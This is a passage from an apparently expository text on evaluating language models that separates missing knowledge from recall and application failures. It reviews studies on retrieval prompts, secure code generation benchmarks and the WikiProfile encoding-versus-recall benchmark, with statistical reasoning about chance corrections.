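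Of the 110 wrong answers, rerunning the unchanged prompt corrects 11 and adding the reminder corrects 52. Adding the cue corrects 20 that the reminder did not, and adding the fact corrects another 16. The remaining 22 stay wrong throughout.

Some of these corrections happened by chance. The matched retry corrected 10 percent of the failures, so the reminder's run would probably have corrected about 11 without the reminder. At the same rate, about 6 of the 58 failures left after the reminder and 4 of the 38 left after the cue would be corrected by chance. These last two estimates are probably a little high, since the answers that vary most from run to run tend to be corrected in the earlier runs. Running the unchanged prompt three times would replace both estimates with measurements.

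| What first repaired the answer | Count | Expected by chance | Net count | What the net count suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52 | 11 | 41 | Deployment-time failure: the model had the fact and did not apply it |
| Topic cue | 20 | 6 | 14 | Deployment-time failure: the model did not recall the fact without help |
| Stated fact | 16 | 4 | 12 | Missing knowledge, as an upper limit |
| Nothing | 22 | – | 22 | Another cause, such as missing skill or a faulty question |

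Of the 110 failures, 55 therefore look like deployment-time failures, at most 11 percent look like missing knowledge, and 20 percent look like something else. Chance accounts for the other 21, which the model got right on an unchanged retry. Unless the model was guessing, it can produce those answers, so these 21 are not evidence of missing knowledge.

An evaluator who compared only the default prompt with the full condition could have seen up to 88 failures corrected and concluded that missing facts caused 80 percent of the failures.

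The full condition turns 14 of the 90 right answers wrong and the retry turns 8 wrong, so the added text seems to account for a net 6. Whether that difference is more than chance depends on how many items the two groups share. If all 8 are among the 14, then 6 items were wrong only in the full condition and none only in the retry, and the exact two-sided p-value is 0.03. If the groups share only 4 items, the counts are 10 and 4, and p is 0.18. If they share none, the counts are 14 and 8, and p is 0.29. The evaluator therefore has to record the result for every item, not just the totals. Even a real net harm would not show its cause, which might be distraction, a misleading sentence or something else.

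The retry also shows that a score can stay nearly stable while many answers change. It rescued 11 items and harmed 8, so 19 answers changed but the score rose only from 90 to 93. McNemar's statistic for the two runs is (3 − 1)²/19, or 0.2, which is consistent with chance. The reminder's advantage over the retry among the 110 failures is far beyond chance. Even if the 52 items rescued by the reminder and the 11 rescued by the retry did not overlap, the statistic would be (41 − 1)²/63, or 25.

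The net counts can't be used to label a particular question. If the model got question 17 wrong by default and right with the reminder, the question may be one of the 41 or one of the 11, and the two answers don't show which. To diagnose question 17, the evaluator has to run it many times in each condition. If the model answered correctly in 2 of 20 default runs and 17 of 20 runs with the reminder, that would be good evidence that the reminder made the difference.

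### An instruction that repaired most failures

Many assistants answer from reference material that covers only part of a question. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote 30 cases for a pilot study, each with a three-part question and material that covered one, two or all three parts. In one case, a visa applicant asked whether they had to pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare was then free and whether their family was covered. A good answer would use the material where it applied and leave the other parts open.

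Given the material but no instruction on how to use it, claude-haiku-4-5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the parts the material didn't cover, and the smaller llama3.1:8b did so on 90 percent. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0 and 6 percent. The instruction contained no facts about visas or fees, so both models must already have been able to tell, in nearly all cases, what the material covered.

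But it did give them information about the task. The default prompt didn't include a requirement that answers stay within the material, and many users would welcome a helpful addition from the model's own knowledge. The 71 and 90 percent are therefore better read as what these models do when nobody states the requirement than as a failure to meet it.

With the instruction, the smaller model withheld answers on 7 percent of the parts that the material covered, up from 1 percent. This increase corresponds to harmed items. The larger model withheld none. Both models still occasionally overstated the material, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". The measured rate depended on the grader. One judge model found unsupported additions in 2 and 8 percent of the covered parts, and a stronger judge found them in 17 and 19 percent of the same answers. Both judges found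 the large fall in unsupported claims about uncovered parts.

Mohammadi's earlier runs also show why the retry and the new condition should run at about the same time. At temperature 0, nine of ten runs of one case gave the same answer, but three more runs six days later all gave the opposite answer.

### Supplying the facts

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, changed the supplied information instead. The benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the songs by one artist that were nominated for a particular award. Answers are scored from 0 to 100 and lose points for both missing and invented entries. The best score without thinking was 36.5. The researchers then gave nine models the Wikipedia page behind each question as oracle context, which is correct and relevant information that stands in for perfect retrieval.

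Scores rose by 34 to 65 points when the models were given the pages. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6 to 84.7. Gemma 4 31B went from 16.0 to 80.5 and overtook GPT-5.4 mini, which had scored 11 points higher without them. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that knowledge is the main bottleneck.

That conclusion covers both facts the models never stored and facts they stored but didn't recall. A Wikipedia table supplies missing facts, but it also lists every candidate, which can help a model recall facts it already stored. The 34 to 65 points are therefore an upper limit on the effect of missing facts. The experiment didn't test a topic cue alone, such as the page's title without its contents, which might have tightened that limit. Thinking also raised scores, though by much less. Because thinking adds no outside information, at least part of the shortfall came from how the models used what was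 already in their weights.

The errors that remain when the model has the page are more informative about skill. Ministral 3 3B scored only 37.6, with 43.7 on simple lists and 28.7 on lists that needed details for each entry. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.0 and 82.8 on the same two kinds of list. The small model evidently has trouble extracting and arranging facts even when it has them.

### Correct and corrupted prerequisites

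When a task has several steps, an evaluator can supply the answers to the earlier steps and see whether the last one succeeds. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, built a benchmark called CADET on this idea for models that take images as well as text. It divides 10 tasks into 46 smaller ones and marks which depend on which. The answers that a step depends on are its prerequisites. For each step, the researchers measured success in three states:

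- natural capability (NC), with no prerequisites supplied;
- intrinsic capability (IC), with correct ones supplied;
- resilience capability (RC), with wrong ones supplied.

The difference IC − NC estimates how many failures came from errors in earlier steps, and 1 − IC is what remains when those steps are right. Averages over 12 models were:

| Kind of step | NC | IC | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
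| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | about 51% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

When these models are given correct prerequisites, cognitive steps rank second instead of last, and the more persistent weaknesses are in judging space and time. Natural capability alone would suggest that the models are worst at reasoning.

Wrong prerequisites lowered success on perception and spatial steps in all 12 models, as one would expect, but raised it on cognitive steps in 10 of the 12. Since false answers can't have informed the models, a likely explanation is that the list of intermediate questions helped them break the problem up. Some of the 54 percent may therefore come from that structure rather than from correct facts. The correct and wrong prerequisites also differed in format, since many correct answers came with marks drawn on the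 image and the wrong ones were text only.

Hu and colleagues also measure how much a single prerequisite matters. The S-Score is the share of failures that supplying it recovers, or zero if supplying it doesn't help:

S = (success with it supplied − natural success) / (1 − natural success)

In one task, supplying one of the prerequisites raised success from 0.27 to 0.65, so S is 0.38/0.73, or 0.52. This is a lower bound on the share of failures rescued, because the 38-point gain is rescued items minus harmed ones. If the addition harmed 5 items in every 100, it rescued 43 of the 73 failures, or 59 percent. The companion N-Score starts with every prerequisite supplied and gives the share of successes lost when one is withheld or corrupted.

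Supplying only the prerequisite with the highest S-Score brought 84 percent of the gain from supplying all of them. That prerequisite was often not the one that models answered least accurately on its own. In tasks with about five prerequisites, supplying the one with the highest S-Score brought 76 percent of the full gain, compared with 36 percent for the one with the lowest accuracy. An evaluator who can supply only one fact should therefore try several candidates rather than assume that the fact the model answers least accurately will help most.

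### When conditions differ in more than one way

All these comparisons fail if the prompts differ in any other way. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, reports and retracts a mistake of this kind. Canedo gave six models 125 questions with facts from a knowledge graph, a database of short statements such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea", and instructed them to answer "using only the provided facts". For comparison, the models answered the same questions with no facts and a prompt that let them use their own knowledge.

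Supplying facts seemed to lower the score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.082 on questions that required three linked facts and by 0.338 on questions that required four. Canedo first took this to mean that such text interferes with reasoning. But the instructions also differed, because only the prompts with facts restricted the models to the supplied facts. With no facts in the prompt, the models scored 0.299 when they could use their own knowledge and 0.035 under that restriction. When both conditions had the restriction, supplying facts raised the score by 0.268 on three-fact questions and by 0.147 on four-fact questions, though the four-fact increase was not statistically significant with only 12 questions.

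The mistake is easy to make because an instruction to use the supplied facts looks pointless once the facts are removed, so deleting it seems harmless.

Matching the prompts is also not enough to show what a model has stored. When the prompt forbade models to use their own knowledge, supplying facts raised the score on one-fact questions from 0.014 to 0.823. That gain can't measure missing knowledge, because the models may have known the facts but weren't allowed to use them. A test for missing knowledge should let the model answer from its weights both with and without the supplied facts.

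Canedo could not measure how much the restriction lowers the score when the right facts are present. The restrictive prompt required a line beginning with "Answer:", while the permissive one let models reply in ordinary prose. On the same stored answers, the restriction appeared to lower the score by 0.045 when the grading program had a backup method for reading prose, and to raise it by 0.039 when the program had no backup. Both differences were statistically significant. Every condition should therefore ask for the same output format, and someone should check by hand that the grader reads the answers from each condition equally well.

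## A worked test: why models write insecure code

People who ask a model for a web application seldom mention security, and the model often writes a program that works but lets an attacker in. The model may not know secure practice, or it may know it and not apply it. Researchers have tried to determine which by adding reminders, topic cues, stated facts and irrelevant text to prompts, so this case shows how these conditions perform on real data.

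In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked the model QwQ 32B for a function that greets a user by name on a web page. Its code put the name into the page unchanged. An attacker could therefore register a piece of code as a name, and the browser of anyone who saw the greeting would run it, an attack called cross-site scripting. The usual defence is to escape the name, which means converting characters such as "<" so that the browser displays them instead of treating them as code. When the researchers told the model to write secure code, it reasoned about security but only stripped spaces from the name.

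To write a secure greeting, the model has to notice that a name could contain an attack, know that escaping prevents it, and add the escaping without breaking the greeting. The reminder to look for a danger didn't specify which one, so the model could have failed the second time because it didn't notice the risk or because it didn't know how to prevent it.

### BaxBench and its three prompts

BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests language models on writing complete back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. Functional tests check whether each application works, and then real exploits attack it, for example by sending database commands disguised as ordinary input. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, the exploits succeeded against around half of the working programs.

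Each task comes with three prompts. The default prompt doesn't mention security. The general reminder tells the model to follow security best practices. The third prompt lists the exact weaknesses that the exploits will test and tells the model to avoid them. BaxBench calls this list unrealistic, since a developer could rarely foresee every weakness, and uses it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve.

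The general reminder helped reasoning models. Wang and colleagues report that these models wrote vulnerable code about as often as other models by default, but avoided vulnerabilities effectively when told to.

Two 2026 papers give results for newer models. Farinha's *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* quotes the published scores of Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking, and *SoK*, by Patir, Guo and colleagues, reports tests of two other models. The table shows how many of every 100 programs fall into each of three groups.

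| Model and prompt | Working and secure | Working but exploitable | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, default | 56.1 | 30.1 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, general reminder | 66.1 | 18.6 | 15.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, exact weaknesses | 68.6 | 12.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, default | 34.2 | 18.4 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, general reminder | 38.3 | 15.5 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, default | 3.8 | 9.0 | 87.2 |
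| Qwen2.5-14B, general reminder | 5.1 | 7.1 | 87.8 |

The reminder cut Claude Opus 4.5's exploitable programs by more than a third without giving any security facts, so the model must already have known how to secure most of the programs the reminder fixed. Listing the exact weaknesses cut exploitable programs by another 6 in every 100, but secure, working programs rose by only 2.5 in every 100 because more programs stopped working.

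Qwen2.5-14B's score of 3.8 is weak evidence about security. Most of its programs didn't work at all, so its main trouble was building a back end.

### Why safer programs fail more tests

Farinha investigated this loss of working programs by giving Claude Opus 4.5 security requirements from a manual. The requirements were chosen from the task description alone, without knowledge of the exploits. On 28 tasks with one attempt each, six programs that worked by default failed when the requirements were added. Two of the six had ordinary coding errors, such as a validator that rejected every valid expression. The other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least 8 characters, but the test logged in with "pass1". Another would not start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplied.

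Many users would want those refusals. Farinha also reran programs by a coding agent after replacing the tests' short passwords, weak keys and invalid card numbers with values that meet published standards. With one framework, the requirements had given one fewer secure, working program than the default prompt, and with the new values they gave three more. With another, they had given two fewer and now gave the same number. Farinha wrote the manual and chose the new values after seeing the results, so the evidence is only suggestive, but a list of weaknesses to avoid could easily make a model stricter in the same way.

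Some of the damage is real, though. Patir and colleagues had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticize and rewrite its own code on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks that also runs functional and security tests. The share of working programs that were secure rose from 71.3 to 95.8 percent, but the share of all programs that worked fell from 84.9 to 59.7 percent, so the share that both worked and were secure fell from 60.5 to 57.1 percent. In one task, the model replaced the requested encryption method with a more modern one, and the program meant to decrypt the result could no longer read it.

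A model could get a perfect security score by writing programs that don't run, because a program that won't start is safe from most exploits. An evaluator should therefore make the combined score the main result.

A plain reminder did much less harm on the same tasks. On the security tests, it rescued 20 tasks and harmed 6, an imbalance unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009). On the functional tests, it rescued 6 and harmed 9, which is consistent with no effect.

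### BRACE, condition by condition

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed attempt to separate unused knowledge from missing knowledge. Its method, BRACE, has two stages. First, a selector model reads the coding task and names the weaknesses the code might have. It picks them from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. Second, a program adds the catalogue's descriptions and remedies for those weaknesses to the task, and the target model writes the code. The selector was Gemma 4 31B in all the main experiments.

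The researchers used CyberNative, a set of coding questions that tend to produce vulnerable answers, with 142 test questions in each of C++, Java and Python. They tested six commercial models with thinking switched off, and four small open models: Qwen3 8B and 14B, and Gemma 3 4B and 12B. The figures below are the percentages of answers judged safe, averaged over the three languages.

| What the model received | Commercial models | Small open models |
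|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 21.8 | 17.8 |
| A general instruction to write secure code | 84.3 | 33.9 |
| Descriptions and remedies for random weaknesses | not tested | 44.2 |
| Names of three weaknesses picked by the selector | not tested | 88.0 |
| Names, descriptions and remedies (full BRACE) | 95.4 | 91.2 |
| Its own draft and its own review of that draft | not tested | 54.9 |

The rise from 33.9 to 91.2 percent quoted in the study's abstract covers only the small models. The commercial models' default scores on Python ranged from 9.9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A one-line reminder accounts for 62.5 of the 73.6 points (85 percent) that the commercial models gained between the bare task and full BRACE, compared with 16.1 of 73.4 points (22 percent) for the small models. Comparing the commercial models' default scores with the 91.2 percent would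 therefore wrongly suggest that task-specific cues produced most of their improvement.

The random weaknesses are a good control, because they came in the same format and from the same catalogue. Relevant weaknesses beat them by 47 points, so security vocabulary alone can't explain the effect.

Names without descriptions did nearly as well as the full text, and even a single name brought the average to 83 percent. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the cue activates knowledge the model already has. This is good evidence, but some catalogue names nearly state the remedy. For example, "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input" implies that the code should check the size of the input.

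### How the study judged safety

The CyberNative scores depend on a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, which the researchers trained to classify code as safe or unsafe. It correctly classified 95.5 percent of the code in the dataset but only 83.8 percent of 142 Python programs that models had written and people had labelled. Of those 142, it misclassified 13 of the 60 unsafe programs and 10 of the 82 safe ones.

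If the judge always rejected safe code at that rate, no model could score above about 88 percent. Yet every commercial model scored over 95 percent on Python with BRACE. The judge's error rate must therefore vary with the kind of code, and it may be lenient towards code that looks defensive. Correcting the averages would require checking a sample from each condition by hand.

The judge also doesn't run the code or check that it does what the user asked, and some of the questions ask for something unsafe. One tells the model to copy a long string into a 10-character space with `strcpy`, a function that doesn't check whether the text will fit. A model that obeys writes vulnerable code, and the judge marks it down. BRACE's answer replaced `strcpy` with a safer function and shortened the user's string. That may be what a good assistant should do, but the low default scores then partly measure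 obedience, and a reminder to write secure code indicates which of two conflicting demands to follow.

Benchmarks that run the code show the same ordering with much smaller gaps. On CWEval, the four small models produced at least one secure, working program in ten tries on 51 percent of tasks with the general reminder and on 62 percent with BRACE. CyberNative allowed only one try, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. Still, a 10-point gain measured by running the code is a safer basis for a decision than a 57-point gain scored by the judge.

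### Was the knowledge dormant?

Xu and colleagues call the gap "knowledge dormancy", meaning that the models have the security knowledge but don't express it. This is largely right for the commercial models, since a general instruction was enough to bring out most of the remedies.

The small models are harder to diagnose because another model identified the risk for them. A small model that writes secure code after reading "cross-site scripting" has the knowledge to prevent it, but may be unable to identify that risk on its own. If so, the model lacks a skill, and calling its knowledge dormant would hide that. The same would be true of the dietitian's model if it could plan around vitamin K but could never identify vitamin K as the issue.

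Xu and colleagues tried each small model as the selector on CWEval and counted how often the benchmark's own label was among its first three choices. Gemma 4 31B scored 58 percent and the small models scored between 9 and 33 percent, so the small models seem much worse at detecting the danger. But the test requires the exact catalogue number, and a model can detect a danger without having learned its number. The model also has to answer in a set format, and Gemma 3 4B gave unreadable answers on 35 of the 119 tasks.

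In the self-review test, each small model wrote a draft from the task alone, then reviewed it for faults and suggested repairs. In a new conversation, the same model used the draft and this advice to write a corrected version. The safe share rose from 17.8 to 54.9 percent, about half of BRACE's gain. Since nobody had named a weakness, this gain came from the model's own ability to notice weaknesses as well as its knowledge of how to fix them.

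The other half should not all be attributed to noticing, because the two conditions also differed in other ways. In the self-review condition, the model repaired an existing draft without the catalogue text, while under BRACE it wrote new code with the catalogue's remedies in view. A cleaner comparison would let each small model choose its own three weaknesses, then give it the names of those weaknesses in BRACE's format. If the score stayed near 88 percent, the models could notice the risks when asked. If it fell to near 44 percent, their choices would be no more useful than random ones.

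Gemma 4 31B went through something like this in some experiments, where it was also a target and received the risks it had picked out as selector. On BaxBench's Python, JavaScript and Go tasks, the share of its programs that were both secure and working rose from 33.8 percent by default to 37.3 percent with the general reminder and 42.2 percent with BRACE. On CWEval, it scored 3 points higher with BRACE than with the reminder. The catalogue's remedies may have helped, and the gains are small enough that they need a matched retry. But the gains suggest that this model can identify risks when that is its only task, and makes less use of that ability when it also has to write the program.

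### Noticing, knowing and implementing

Models' answers to direct questions suggest that they know common remedies. Patir and colleagues turned 456 rules from secure-coding guides into 6,382 questions about what each rule requires, why it matters, and how and when to apply it. Four models, including Qwen2.5-14B, which wrote few secure back ends, averaged between 86 and 97 percent on each guide. Because the questions identify the relevant practice, a high score is weak evidence that a model would think of it unprompted.

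Models can be trained to notice security risks better. Wang and colleagues trained QwQ 32B on 1,327 worked solutions in which a stronger model considered which weaknesses might apply before writing the code. The share of the model's CWEval programs that were both secure and working, when it was given no reminder, rose from 48.2 to 62.2 percent. Training only on injection flaws, such as cross-site scripting, also improved its results on memory errors, which need quite different fixes. This suggests that the model probably learned to look for risks more than it learned specific fixes.

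The researchers also trained the model on worked solutions written from prompts that already named the right weaknesses. Naming the weaknesses in the prompt helped the untrained model more than any other help it was given, but the resulting solutions were worse training material. Wang and colleagues explain that these solutions took the weaknesses as given and skipped the search for them. If the main problem had been that the model didn't know the remedies, training on these solutions should have worked at least as well.

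Newer agents can still miss a risk while writing code and find it afterwards. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The agents included ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the agents reviewed the vulnerable code they had written, they identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. General security hints in the original request made such flaws less common but didn't eliminate them.

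Telling a model which flaw to avoid doesn't always help. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave five models a prompt that asked for secure code and specifically for guards against integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space that holds it. The average share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8 to 60.8 percent, and the rate of memory allocation flaws, which overflow often causes, hardly changed. The models may have failed to connect the instruction with the line of code that needed it. The paper's own detection tool, which determined what counted as vulnerable, may also have applied a stricter standard for guards than the models did.

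Extra detail can even make a model worse at writing safe code. On C++ tasks, Gemma 3 4B wrote safe code 86.6 percent of the time when given only the names of three weaknesses, and 57.0 percent when also given their descriptions and remedies. It evidently knew enough to act on the names, so the drop isn't a sign of missing knowledge.

Tools helped more than reminders in Patir and colleagues' experiments. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini worked as an agent with files and a command line, the share of its CWEval programs that were both secure and working rose from 60.5 to 91.6 percent. A reminder raised it to 72.3 percent. The tools didn't change the model's weights, so most of its default failures on these short tasks can't have come from a lack of knowledge. On BaxBench, which asks for complete applications, the same tools raised the share to only 41.8 percent.

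How much each of the three matters therefore depends on the model and the task. Commercial models mostly know the remedies for common weaknesses and can notice many of the risks once someone mentions security. Small models know many of the same remedies but depend much more on being told which risk to look for. For whole applications, much of the remaining problem is implementation. Even when its prompt listed the exact weaknesses, Claude Opus 4.5 produced 12 exploitable programs and 19 broken ones in every 100, and failure to notice the risk can't explain either group.

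## Test whether a fact the model cannot produce is stored

In the coding experiments, reminders and topic cues often showed that a model already knew the remedy. When no reminder or cue works, the weights may lack the fact, or they may store it in a form that ordinary questions don't elicit. An evaluator can look for a stored fact by giving the model more help than a user would, such as the text around the fact, a set of options or the first letter of the answer. But all of these can also help a model work out an answer it never learned.

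### Encoding and recall in WikiProfile

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The ten questions are of three kinds:

- Two supply the opening of the Wikipedia page. In one, the text stops just before Paterson's name and the model has to continue it. In the other, the same text leads up to a question asking for the bassist's name.
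- Four supply no passage. Two ask in different words who the bassist was, and two ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians.
- Four repeat the questions without a passage as multiple choice, with four options each.

A question that names the band and asks for the bassist is "direct" because it follows the order of the source text, where the band comes first. One that names the bassist and asks for the band is "reverse". Reverse questions are hard to write because the details they give may fit more than one answer. For example, other films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival besides *There's Still Tomorrow*, so a reverse question with that answer also has to name the director.

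The model answers every question eight times at temperature 1, and another model grades the answers. The model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded, or stored in the weights, if the model passes at least one of the two passage questions with thinking off. The passage comes from Wikipedia, a standard source of training text, so it resembles the conditions under which the model learned the fact. A fact counts as known if the model passes all four questions that have no passage. The researchers test this with thinking off and with thinking on. The multiple-choice questions are a separate measure.

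The results sort facts into five profiles.

| Profile | Passage questions | Four questions without a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Fails both | Fails, even with thinking |
| Recall failure | Passes at least one | Fails, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Passes at least one | Passes without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Passes at least one | Passes only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | Fails both | Passes only with thinking |

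The next table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for the 13 models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 | 11.4 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 18.1 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 26.9 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 0.5 |
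| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.9 | 28.1 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

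Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, encoded 98 and 95 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26 and 34 percent. Thinking recovered 58 and 64 percent of those, and between 40 and 65 percent across all the models trained to think. In the Gemma 3 family, increasing model size from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut encoding failures from 85 to 23 percent but raised recall failures from 13 to 32 percent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the strongest models is recalling facts, not storing them.

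### A stricter rule for knowing than for storing

Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the passing rules. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. If it passed every question independently 90 percent of the time, with or without the passage, it would encode 99 percent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66 percent (0.9⁴). About a third of the facts would seem to be stored but out of reach, even though the passage had made no difference.

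In practice, a model tends to pass or fail the questions about one fact together, which makes the effect smaller. But it can still be large. Suppose a model passes every question about half the facts, and has a 70 percent chance on each question about the other half, again with or without the passage. Then

encoded = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.3²) = 95.5 percent

known = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7⁴ = 62.0 percent

GPT-5 scores 95.3 and 61.6 percent without thinking. These two totals alone can't show that GPT-5 has stored facts it can't produce, though they also don't show that it behaves like the imaginary model.

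As a robustness check, Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold for passing a question from half of the answers to as much as 99 percent. The strongest models still encoded nearly everything, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors. This doesn't settle the matter, because the passing rules alone would produce the same trend. A higher threshold makes each question harder to pass, and passing four questions in four, which counts as knowing a fact, then becomes rare much faster than passing one in two, which counts as encoding it. If a model passed each question independently 80 percent of the time, it would encode 96 percent of the facts and know 41 percent.

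The researchers also compared questions that reused the source's wording with natural rephrasings, and found no significant difference in 104 tests. Neither wording was harder on average, although a model may have passed different facts with each. Resampling the eight answers changed the totals by at most about half a point, and a second grader agreed on 98.2 percent of the answers it checked. Sampling noise and grading errors are therefore unlikely explanations, but these checks did not test the passing rules.

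A fairer test would apply the same rule to the passage questions and the direct questions. The passage question that asks for the bassist and the first direct question have almost the same wording, so the difference between their pass rates would measure what the passage adds. Anyone who builds a test like WikiProfile should report the pass rate for each question before combining the results.

GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded, both reverse questions on 74 percent, and all four on about 65 percent. So it answers correctly on about half of the facts it "failed to recall" when the question follows the order of the source, as in "Who was Love and Money's bassist?"

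### Could the passage give the answer away?

The passage test assumes that the model completes the text from memory. But the Love and Money passage also gives the band's home city, its founding year and the names and instruments of the other members, and a model might use such details to infer a missing name. To limit this, WikiProfile turns thinking off during the test and leaves out answers that the model selecting the facts judged easy to guess. However, the passage needs enough detail to leave only one correct answer, and that detail can serve as clues.

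Gemma 3 1B passed a passage question for only 14 percent of the facts, so most of the answers aren't obvious to a weak reader. A stronger model could infer many more. An evaluator can measure this with similar passages about events after the model's training ended, where a correct completion can only come from inference. If the model completes a share i of these and a share E of the original passages, the stored share is roughly

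s = (E − i) / (1 − i)

This assumes that inference works equally well on both sets. Even if Gemini 3 Pro could infer 40 percent of unseen answers, its stored share would fall only from 98 to about 97 percent, because few facts would be left for it to infer. For Gemma 3 27B, the same rate would lower the stored share from 76 to 61 percent. The control therefore matters most for weaker models, and for specialist subjects where even a strong model may have stored little.

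Failing both passage questions doesn't prove that a fact is missing either. With thinking, GPT-5 mini knew 3.2 percent of the facts despite failing both passage questions about them. It may have inferred these facts, or the passage may have been a poor cue for facts it had stored.

Evaluators can apply the passage method to other texts. For the dietitian's model, they could use a patient leaflet on warfarin that stops just before "vitamin K". A full WikiProfile run on a frontier model costs about $500, but much less without the multiple-choice questions.

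### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded popular facts and 63.3 percent of the encoded rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The researchers take this to mean that models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

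The passing rules could also produce this pattern. A model that passed 95 percent of questions about popular facts and 85 percent of those about rare ones, with or without the passage, would show a gap of 2 points in encoding and 29 in recall. The result shows that Gemini 3 Pro can produce nearly all the rare facts under some prompt, but it is weaker evidence that rarity affects recall more than storage.

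The comparison between direct and reverse questions is fairer, because each direction has two questions and the model must pass both. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions, which is the reversal curse seen in the example of the celebrity's parent. Counting only encoded facts might have favoured the direct questions, because the passage questions have the same answers as they do, but the researchers found the same difference when they counted all facts.

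The disadvantage disappeared on multiple-choice questions, where nine models did better in reverse and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have learned the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But a model given "Love and Money" as an option could instead recall the fact in its original order, from the band to its bassist, and check whether the name matches. Either way, the model has the fact, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the reverse failure. However, recognising the band doesn't show that the weights hold a usable link from Paterson to the band.

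### Thinking as an aid to recall

Thinking helped most where recall was worst. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the difference between the two types from 9 points to 2. Each question asks for a single fact and needs no chain of reasoning, so it isn't obvious why thinking helps.

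In models trained to think, thinking increased the number of questions they answered correctly nearly every time. More varied answers would give a model more chances to be right, but variety alone can't explain this increase. Most of the Gemma 3 models, which have no such training and were only told to reason first, became more likely to give at least one correct answer but less likely to answer correctly consistently. Telling a model to think step by step is therefore not a full substitute for trained thinking when testing recall.

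With thinking, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they had previously failed to recall, but only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly helps models reach stored facts. The first range is probably somewhat too high, because models would also have recalled some facts that narrowly missed the threshold on a second run without thinking, and nobody has subtracted those.

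To test why thinking helps Gemini 2.5 Flash answer factual questions, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the text of its thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter even when the words carry no information. On the first set, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and it never reached that of real thinking.

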